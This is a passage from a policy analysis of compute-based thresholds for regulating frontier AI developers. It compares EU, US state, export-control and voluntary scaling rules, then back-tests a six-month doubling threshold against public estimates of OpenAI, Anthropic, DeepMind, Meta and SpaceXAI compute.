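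Law firms seem to have read the proposal this way. Wilson Sonsini told clients that it would apply to large AI developers and the cloud companies that supply them, and expected BIS to ask about clusters that companies owned or planned to own or acquire. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* describes the duty as one for "developers and owners" of models and clusters. But a developer that reserves a whole cluster for five years and decides everything that runs on it has arguably acquired the cluster in most senses that matter to a regulator, though BIS never had to settle the question.

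If only the provider had to report, the government would have learned that a cluster existed without necessarily learning who used it. The tenant would have come to its attention through the other duty, because any US company planning a training run above 10^26 operations had to say so, whoever owned the chips. But a tenant that rented 300,000 chips to serve customers, or to run many experiments of 10^25 operations each, would have had no such run to declare. (For foreign customers, the order relied on a separate scheme of reports from cloud providers.)

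President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. In a second order that month, he told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one.

### Thresholds on training a model

The EU AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

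An operation counts towards the Act's threshold whether it ran on a purchased chip, a leased one or one that an investor provided free, so a developer gains nothing by switching between these channels. But the Act adds up the compute behind one model, and a developer's total may be many times larger. At full speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, and 250,000 could reach it in about 11. A developer with either fleet could already easily cross the threshold, so growing from the smaller fleet to the larger would change nothing under this test.

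According to ARI, three US states have enacted laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A growth threshold would need a similar aggregation rule, but for chips instead of revenue.

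New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer partly by its total spending on compute to train frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. Later amendments replaced this test, which was at least related to how much compute a developer used, with California's test of $500 million in revenue.

Starting to train a model is enough to trigger the California test, so the state does not have to wait until the model is finished. But by then the chips have already arrived, and the developer may have spent a year assembling them.

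Thresholds on training compute also need a definition of training, which is becoming harder to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether all the compute that runs a model counts as training compute if the model keeps learning while customers use it. If it does, the training compute of one popular model could approach the total compute its developer uses.

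Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, even though that model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its reasoning model o1, at about the time of the veto. A growth threshold would not have flagged o1-mini either, unless OpenAI's total compute had been growing unusually fast.

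### Limits on exported chips

Export rules count hardware more directly than the rules above. The most detailed was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in the first tier could import chips with few restrictions. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that arms-embargoed countries in the third, such as China and Russia, could not import advanced chips at all. The second tier, which included most of the world, had caps on chip imports.

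The basic cap for a second-tier country was about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips through 2027, and an agreement with the US government could double it. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allocation in a country, and this allocation rose in steps to about 320,000 H100s' worth. The rule set these amounts in "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's peak operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP. Dividing a cap by that number gives a figure much like the H100-equivalents that analysts use, which shows that a regulator can write such a unit into law.

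One provision let a buyer receive up to about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips per calendar year without a licence, and these did not count against the country's cap. The limit on new deliveries was an absolute amount, not a growth factor, so it was the same however many chips the buyer already had. Another 1,700 chips would bring a company with 1,000 to 2.7 times its original stock, but would add less than 2% to the stock of a company with 100,000.

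All these limits applied to chips that entered a country. A company in a capped country could rent computing power from a data centre in the United States without using any of that country's allocation. The rule was therefore close to a single-channel threshold on hardware, and it mostly counted chips by country, though a country may contain many developers or none.

The AI Diffusion Rule never affected a buyer. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

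#### The draft of March 2026

Between these dates the Trump administration considered a replacement with tiers based on the number of chips. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters story published by the Indian Express in March 2026, describes a draft in which even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. An exemption would have been available if the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient used software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government. Installations of up to 200,000 could also have required visits by US officials. For larger installations, the foreign country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

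In an analysis of the leaked terms, Fudan University describes the tiers as a classification by scale of procurement. The lowest tier reportedly covered fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent in other chips. A buyer that went from 900 chips to 90,000, a hundredfold increase, would have moved up a tier, but so would a buyer that went from 90,000 to 110,000, an increase of 22%. The tiers depended on how many chips a buyer wanted and did not measure how fast that number grew.

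The draft never became a public proposal. It went to other government agencies in late February, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported. A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration.

#### A rule that counts rented compute

The November 2026 rule is the clearest example of a law in force that counts compute by who uses it. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s. At full speed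 in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations, so the threshold is low for frontier training.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the count adds together capacity in "linked" data centres that share computing resources or workloads, and it includes access through an intermediary. A data centre that later starts to serve a covered company needs permission even for chips it has had for years. Sellers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

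These features address several of the problems of counting compute across channels. The rule takes into account who rents the chips and who the tenant's parent company is, not just who owns the chips. However, it does not appear to add up everything that one tenant rents. As the National Law Review describes the rule, a company could rent the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of twenty unlinked data centres, or 14,000 in total, and remain below the threshold at every one. The threshold also measures size rather than growth, and the rule applies only to companies from certain countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, so a regulator has to trust or verify that the exempt chips do only exempt work, as with the "safety chips" discussed earlier.

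The legal history shows how much can depend on a word like "possess". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. A 2023 rule forbade sending chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies read this as still allowing rentals, but that BIS now maintains the phrase always covered rented compute. A rule on total compute would be better if it named each channel instead of relying on a general verb.

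### Rules for whole organisations

A growth threshold applies to organisations, so the most similar size rules are those that cover developers based on their overall spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for such a rule, which would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute, require both a level of spending and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or accept either.

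The main argument for entity-based rules is that companies change more slowly than models. A new training technique can make a definition of training compute out of date within months, but the list of companies that spend billions on AI is short and fairly stable, and legislators can follow it without technical expertise. Entity-based rules also cover dangers that are not properties of any model, such as a company's poor protection of a secret training method.

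The obvious way to avoid such a rule is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before, citing tests of common control in banking and doctrines that let courts look past the separate legal identities of related companies. They add that few companies can claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt by one of them would be easy to notice. Their argument is persuasive for subsidiaries but less so for a cloud partner that supplies a developer without controlling it, which is the more common arrangement.

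#### Does spending cover every channel?

In principle, a spending threshold covers compute however a developer obtains it, because the developer has to pay for it either way. In practice, the result depends on how the law defines spending. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year and a developer buys 50,000 H100s at their 2022 price of $34,000, for a total of $1.7 billion. If "spending" means cash paid, the purchase alone puts the developer over the threshold. If it means the expense in the accounts, and the developer spreads the cost over five years, the figure is $340 million a year. If the developer instead leases the same chips for five years at the same total cost, it spends $340 million a year under either definition. Under the cash definition, a developer could therefore keep its chip spending below the threshold by leasing instead of buying.

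Any definition would understate compute that investors supply at a discount, and would miss compute supplied within a corporate group unless the law required the parent to assign it a cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also counts only research and development, so it would exclude chips that serve customers, although a developer can switch many of them to research later.

Total research spending has the opposite fault of including things other than compute, especially salaries. A test that counted only spending on compute would be closer to a growth threshold, and the clause on planned spending could give some advance notice. But growth in spending on compute does not reliably indicate growth in compute, as the figures on rental prices showed.

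ARI's blueprint covers a developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. The two tests probably overlap a good deal. H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need roughly 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The spending test mainly excludes developers that completed a large training run in the past and now train little.

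Since both conditions have to hold, the blueprint would not cover a developer that multiplied its fleet by five but had not begun a large run. ARI does want developers already covered to file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far AI systems have automated their own research, and to report any material change within four business days. These reports could reveal an acceleration that a chip count would miss, such as AI agents suddenly taking over most of a developer's experiments, but they would not show how many chips were behind the change.

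#### The case for revenue or capability instead

A revenue test is simple to apply because companies already calculate their revenue, auditors check it, and nobody has to decide how many old chips equal a new one. It also exempts start-ups and universities without any technical definition. But revenue is a rather poor measure of risk. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product could have a very large fleet of chips and almost no revenue, while a retailer that trained one large model would have revenue far above $500 million from business unrelated to AI. This matters less in California, where the revenue test applies only to developers that have already met the compute test. Used alone, a revenue test would be a poor measure of compute, and revenue would usually grow only after a company had the chips that made the growth possible.

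Capability tests target what regulators care about. ARI expects efficiency gains to make the threshold of 10^26 operations steadily less useful, so it wants the regulator to revise the number on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities. A capability-based definition is the better approach for a developer that improves its methods without adding chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a test can work as a trigger yet. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and a dangerous ability may first emerge partway through training, when it is hardest to assess. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under regulation. Counting chips does not create this incentive, which is another reason to use compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose.

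### Rules that measure change over time

The best-known growth factor in AI safety is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that the company first published in 2023. The policy required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A model that uses twice as much compute as its predecessor, with methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. The policy also required tests every three months to catch improvements from other sources.

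A 2024 revision kept the factor of four but applied it to areas relevant to serious risks, comparing each new model with the last one that Anthropic had fully assessed. It also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

The factor resembles k in the formula for a growth threshold, but it has no measurement window and no count of chips. It compares one model with another, however long the interval between them. If a developer keeps 100,000 chips and trains its next model for forty days instead of ten, with the same methods, effective compute rises fourfold and the trigger applies, although capacity has not changed. If the developer instead expands to 400,000 chips and uses all the new ones to serve customers, capacity quadruples, but the trigger does not apply because there is no new model.

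Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, the main thing any hardware count misses. But it relies on the developer's own estimate of its efficiency, which outsiders can hardly check, and it gives a later warning than a chip count.

The same policy also set a threshold based on a growth rate, for AI systems able to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's leading model had grown about 35 times a year from early 2018 to early 2024. It defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of such growth in one, which is 35 × 35, or very roughly 1,000 times in a year (about 32 times in six months). This far exceeds the factors of 2 or 3 considered earlier because it includes efficiency gains and because Anthropic meant it to identify an extraordinary event. Such an event might be well under way before anyone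 could measure a full year of growth, although the definition also allowed for projected growth.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and plans for improving safety, and dropped the fourfold trigger. The new version still covers AI that greatly speeds up research, but defines it by what AI systems can do. Acquiring chips quickly does not trigger any commitment under either version.

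*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes industry-wide rules under which faster scaling of capabilities would automatically require stronger safeguards. The rules are modelled on Basel III, the international bank standards that require a bank with riskier assets to fund itself with more of its owners' money. The controls on a laboratory would depend on three measures: "Effective Compute-at-Risk", the hours that testers have spent trying to make its systems misbehave, and a score for how reliably the systems follow their intended aims. The proposal concerns systems that laboratories use internally, for research and other work, whether or not they later release them.

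This is the nearest proposal in spirit to a growth threshold. It shares the idea that speed in itself should bring more scrutiny, under a rule fixed in advance, so that officials do not have to win an argument in the middle of an emergency. It also tries to detect risks that build up across several laboratories at once, which a threshold relative to the industry would miss. But the speed that matters is that of capabilities, and a developer's purchases, leases and cloud contracts would affect the result only once they had contributed to a system in internal use. The scheme is also untested. The paper identifies seven ways in which it could fail and sketches a plan for trying it out in exercises. (Bank supervisors did once use a rule based on the growth of a whole institution, which is a closer precedent than Basel III's capital ratios.)

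### Why minimum shares need a total

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed slowing frontier development by regulating how companies use their compute. Under one option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check these shares.

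Auditors can check what share of a developer's compute goes to each use only if they know the total. Suppose a developer controls 250,000 H100-equivalents and must use 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5%, or 12,500, for work on capabilities. If it conceals 50,000 leased chips and declares only 200,000, it can appear to meet both requirements by showing auditors 140,000 chips serving customers and 50,000 on safety research. It then has 10,000 declared chips and 50,000 hidden ones for capabilities, or 24% of its true total. Concealing a fifth of its chips increases its compute for capabilities nearly fivefold, because all of the hidden chips can go to the restricted use.

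Minimum shares would not limit growth, even if developers reported them honestly. If the developer's total rises from 100,000 to 250,000, it still complies as long as its 5% share rises from 5,000 to 12,500. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to also measure capabilities and adjust the minimum shares in response. With a growth threshold, regulators could learn sooner that the shares might need adjusting.

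The AI Futures Project's proposal would also have developers agree not to buy AI-generated training data. A count of the compute a developer controls leaves out these purchases because the data is generated on the supplier's chips, which might even count as serving an outside customer. Auditors would therefore have to examine a developer's data purchases as well as its chips, leases and cloud contracts.

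## What company filings and outside estimates reveal

An outsider could have used public records to notice the largest expansions of AI compute since 2024. Using them to tell whether a particular developer doubled its total within six months is much harder, and for some developers impossible. Companies listed on US stock exchanges publish quarterly accounts, but these are in dollars and cover the whole company. OpenAI and Anthropic published no quarterly accounts in 2024 or 2025, so public knowledge of their compute comes from occasional statements, leaks and their suppliers' filings.

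### What the accounts show, and when

A company's accounts record a new data centre at several stages, from the signing of the first contract to the years after the building opens.

| Record | What it shows | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | Money promised for servers, power, cloud capacity or buildings | After signing, before delivery |
| Leases signed but not begun | Total rent on buildings or equipment that the landlord has yet to hand over | After signing, often years before handover |
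| Capital expenditure | Money spent on equipment and buildings | During construction and around delivery |
| Lease liabilities | Present value of the rent still to pay | From handover |
| Cloud providers' contract backlog | Revenue that customers have signed for and the provider has yet to earn | After signing; it shrinks as the provider delivers |

Leases that have not begun can give the longest warning of growth in compute. Sean explains in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026), an investment newsletter article, that a lease begins for accounting purposes when the landlord hands over the building. A contract signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029 therefore stays off the balance sheet for three years. Until then, the company reports the total future rent in a footnote, without the usual discount for distant payments. By Sean's count, the latest filings of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon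 and Oracle as of November 2026 contained about $1.3 trillion of such leases.

At Meta, this figure rose from $58.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, by OpenCapital's data, to $182.9 billion on 31 March 2026, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly report. BTW Media gives $279.0 billion for 30 June. Sean's growth figure of 27.5% for one quarter implies about $356 billion at the end of September. A threshold of 2 on this line alone would have fired in the spring of 2026, since the total had grown 3.1-fold in six months.

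The lease liabilities on Meta's balance sheet reflected almost none of the growth in its AI compute. Its operating lease liability rose 24% in 2025, from $20.2 billion to $25.2 billion, according to PortfolioSavvy's data. Over the same year, the compute of Meta's AI laboratory roughly quadrupled, based on the median estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Future rent is still a poor measure of compute because it rises when a landlord charges more or a lease runs longer, as well as when a building is larger. Meta's leases run from just over a year to 30 years, and some do not start until 2036. Oracle's start dates are closer together. 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, puts Oracle's future leases at $260 billion, nearly seven times the lease liabilities it had recognised, with start dates in its 2027 to 2029 financial years.

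Purchase commitments also stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and the big buyers do not all count them the same way, according to Sean's *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026). Meta's $237.7 billion of contractual commitments in March 2026 combined rented cloud capacity, servers, data centres and consumer hardware, so a reader cannot tell how much was for chips. Alphabet's and Amazon's commitments include content licences, according to *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan. The same report puts Google's future commitments, including leases, at over $1 trillion, about eight times the level of a year earlier. Some of that rise probably comes from signing contracts further ahead, so it is not a reliable forecast of next year's chips.

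Capital expenditure comes later and is closer to the hardware. Meta (2025) reported $19.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. With its second-quarter 2026 results, Meta (2026) forecast $130–145 billion for the full year, or about $34 billion a quarter. This clearly signals expansion, but some of the money pays for the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Meta's social networks.

Providers report the same contracts in their backlogs. For example, CoreWeave reported that in 2025 OpenAI signed contracts with it worth $22 billion. But providers usually publish one total for all customers, which includes very few on-demand rentals.

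### OpenAI and Anthropic: growth by renting

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), describes the company's policy as "partnering rather than owning". She puts its compute at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed yearly figures like these.

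Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. A rule on chip purchases would have missed almost all of this growth, because OpenAI rents its chips. Companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave bought them, and their accounts combine these purchases with purchases for everyone else.

Suppliers' filings contain some clues about AI companies' spending on compute. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" whose cloud contracts with Nvidia's customers had generated a meaningful amount of revenue. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI thinks the passage very likely refers to it. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists two unnamed customers that provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue. Epoch AI identifies them as Microsoft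 and OpenAI, respectively. If that is right, OpenAI paid CoreWeave about $400 million that quarter, but estimating how many chips this covered requires a price that neither company has to publish.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because Epoch AI's main source for the end of 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI allows for more error than it does with OpenAI's own disclosure, and estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. By the memo's figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its reported cloud spending for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may have been cheaper, or the power and spending figures may rest on different accounting.

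One physical check is Epoch AI's estimate that an Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a Mississippi site that probably also serves Anthropic held about 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible.

Anthropic began renting Colossus 1, which holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, in May 2026. The deal also includes part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. The price became public because the landlord, SpaceX, was about to sell shares and disclosed the terms in its prospectus. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

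To double its compute in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have needed about 1.19 million more H100-equivalents. The additions outsiders can quantify, Colossus 1 and roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents at the Indiana campus, total 480,000, for growth of 1.4 times. Anthropic also reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter. At an assumed price of $1.50 to $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, that would pay for 1.4 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or growth of 1.2 to 1.5 times. Neither calculation shows a doubling, but the first omits every site outsiders do not know about, and the second depends on the assumed price.

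### xAI: growth by building

xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired and renamed SpaceXAI, is the case in which a purchase-only rule would have worked best. It opened Colossus 1 in September 2024 and had doubled it by about February 2025. SpaceX owns the sites and most of the compute that its laboratory uses.

The company said publicly how many chips it had, but detailed accounts came only when SpaceX filed its prospectus on 20 May 2026, 20 months after the first phase opened. SpaceX's AI division accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending in 2025, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the division spent another $7.7 billion, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. At that rate, its 2026 spending would be 2.4 times its 2025 spending.

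Counting only xAI's purchases would have missed the chips it rented. xAI trained its Grok 2 model in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, before it had any chips running in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was renting between 30,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because the prospectus combines cloud rental with "infrastructure" costs and gives only the increase over 2024.

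A purchase-only rule would have made a larger error in 2026, in the opposite direction, by counting chips meant for Anthropic's or Google's use as SpaceX's. By mid-year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites, but Anthropic was using Colossus 1, which left around 1.1 million or somewhat less for SpaceX's own lab. Google was due to start renting another 110,000 GPUs in October, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month.

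### Hyperion: growth through a special-purpose vehicle

A joint venture owns Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (21 October 2025). The partners split the development budget of about $27 billion in the same proportion, so the funds pay about $21.6 billion and Meta pays about $5.4 billion. The joint venture, called Beignet, raised much of the money by selling bonds, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025).

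Meta manages the construction and will rent the entire campus once it is finished. Meta announced that the leases initially run for four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation, so it may have to pay the joint venture a capped sum if it leaves early. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee helped persuade lenders, and the arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's books.

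How much of this project a purchase-only rule would detect depends on what the rule counts and who buys the chips. The $27 billion is for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and the announcement does not mention chips. If Meta buys the chips, a rule that counts chip purchases will detect them when they are delivered. A rule that counts data-centre spending will attribute at most a fifth of the project to Meta, although Meta will use all of it. If another special-purpose vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Meta, both rules will miss them.

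Hyperion was easy to notice. On 5 September 2025, long before the first data hall could open, Bloomberg described the lenders' bidding, and bond investors received a credit rating based on Meta's backing. The accounting record will be less informative. If Meta's footnote includes only the first four years of rent, it will cover a quarter of the guarantee period.

### How outsiders estimate compute

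Researchers have tried to measure compute more directly by listing individual machines, dividing chip sales among buyers, or working from a developer's electricity use.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists individual machines. Between 2019 and March 2025, the leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading public ones by 1.9, or 1.64 and 1.38 per half-year. Deciding which machines to include can be hard. For example, the researchers had few details about Sunway OceanLight, a very large Chinese machine, and were unsure whether its processors counted as AI chips. The bigger problem for a growth threshold is that a list of top machines is a poor guide to a developer's total compute, which can rise when the developer adds medium-sized sites.

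Data on chip sales cover more of the market. To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI (2026) combines Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the capital spending of the large cloud companies. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's own chips to Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

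Ownership data can be misleading about which developers are growing fastest. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned almost no compute, increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025.

Estimates of compute use start from electricity where possible. For OpenAI, Epoch AI takes the gigawatts added each year and assumes that OpenAI's providers filled them with the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay of about a quarter. The result depends heavily on that mix. By Epoch's figures, an H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, while a newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times as much work. A megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work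 of about 1,210 H100s. A developer that replaced all its H100s with GB200s and kept its total power the same would increase its compute by about three-quarters.

What OpenAI's gigawatt figures include is also not certain. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment. If they also cover cooling and other building loads, OpenAI had just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The published interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million only partly accounts for this possibility.

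As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending and typical rental prices. The spending and power estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million respectively, but further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

#### Satellite images and permits

Satellite images can show when a site adds halls, cooling equipment or electrical substations. An analyst can then use permits for generators or grid connections to estimate how much power the site can draw. Estimating the number of chips from that power requires the same assumptions as before.

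Satellite images of Colossus 2 filled a gap in SpaceX's disclosures. The company reported 1.0 GW across its sites for 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's satellite-based model indicated that the site had only its first 110,000 chips in January, so Epoch AI assumed that the second batch was probably not running by the end of 2025. The chip count came from SpaceX, and Epoch AI says it is relatively confident in its Colossus estimates largely because the company has made specific statements.

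An image of a finished building does not show whether the machines inside work. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers.

### A back-test

The test below checks whether growth in these data would have crossed a threshold of a factor of 2 within six months, as in the worked example. Every developer in the test is above the floor of 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of each period. Almost all the published figures are a year apart. Friar does not say when in each year OpenAI reached its figures, so the test follows Epoch AI in treating them as year-end values.

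Yearly figures can still sometimes show whether a developer's compute more than doubled within half a year. If compute grew by more than 4 times in a year, it must have more than doubled in at least one half of that year, because doubling twice gives only 4 times the compute. If it grew by between 2 and 4 times, the answer depends on when the growth happened. The table gives the average growth per half-year.

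| OpenAI | Growth in the year | Average per half-year | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, power | 3.0× | 1.73× | Only if growth was uneven |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 3.7× | 1.94× | Only if growth was uneven |
| 2025, power | 3.2× | 1.78× | Only if growth was uneven |
| 2025, H100-equivalents, from power | 4.5× | 2.13× | Fires |
| 2025, H100-equivalents, from spending | 3.2× | 1.80× | Only if growth was uneven |

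The two methods give different growth figures for OpenAI in 2025, although their totals for the end of the year are nearly the same. The spending estimate shows less growth because it starts from a higher total for 2024. An error that hardly matters for a size threshold can therefore determine whether a growth threshold is met.

Growth did not have to be very uneven for OpenAI's power to cross the threshold too. Its power rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and avoided doubling in either half of the year only if it was between 0.95 and 1.2 GW at midyear. For 2024 the range is 0.3 to 0.4 GW, which is approximate because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW. An additional disclosure each July would have made the test far more useful.

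The next table applies the test to all five large developers in 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates from power, chip ownership and company statements. The rough ranges treat the errors at the two dates as independent, which probably makes them too wide for OpenAI. Misinterpreting what its gigawatt figures measure would affect both years, so the errors would mostly cancel out.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Average growth per half-year | Rough 90% range | Threshold of 2, on median estimates |
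|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 2.13× | 1.7–2.6× | Fires |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 2.39× | 1.9–3.1× | Fires |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.94× | 1.3–2.9× | Only if growth was uneven |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 2.00× | 1.3–3.1× | Borderline |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 1.77× | 1.6–2.0× | Only if growth was uneven |

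For four of the five, the range either extends well above and below 2 or comes close to it, so the data cannot reliably show which developers crossed the threshold. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are especially uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide compute between AI research and other products. Meta's own chips increased about 2.8 times in 2025, from 829,000 to 2.31 million H100-equivalents. Its laboratory's compute appears to have grown faster, partly because of the delay before chips are put into use and partly because Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory's share of them rose from 45% to 52%.

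SpaceXAI is the only company with dated increases in compute, so its growth can be measured over a rolling window. Including about 34,000 rented chips, its total rose from 34,000 to 134,000 H100-equivalents when Colossus 1 opened in September 2024, which met the threshold. Its growth continued to meet the threshold until early March 2025, when the comparison date moved past the opening and growth fell to 1.75 times.

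The next large step, when Colossus 2 opened around October 2025, is ambiguous. The two Colossus sites then had a combined 554,000 H100-equivalents. Six months earlier, Colossus 1 had between 200,000 and 276,000, depending on when its last 30,000 chips came online. With about 61,000 rented chips included at both dates, the total grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4.

Another 110,000 chips came online at Colossus 2 by April 2026. If the site had opened exactly six months earlier, the two sites together had grown 1.5 times over those six months. If it had opened only five and a half months earlier, the six-month comparison would be with Colossus 1 alone, and growth would be 3 times. An analyst who dates construction from occasional images could easily be wrong by two weeks.

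Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have crossed a threshold set relative to industry growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, equivalent to growing by a factor of 1.73 each half-year. Anthropic's median growth was 1.38 times the industry's and OpenAI's was 1.23 times, both below the ratio of 1.5 used earlier.

Public estimates would also have come too late to give early warning. Friar published OpenAI's figure for 2025 on 18 January 2026, which was quick for a yearly number but up to a year after the growth it describes. Epoch AI published its methods and estimates for all five developers in September 2026, after Anthropic had moved into Colossus 1.

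### What stays hidden

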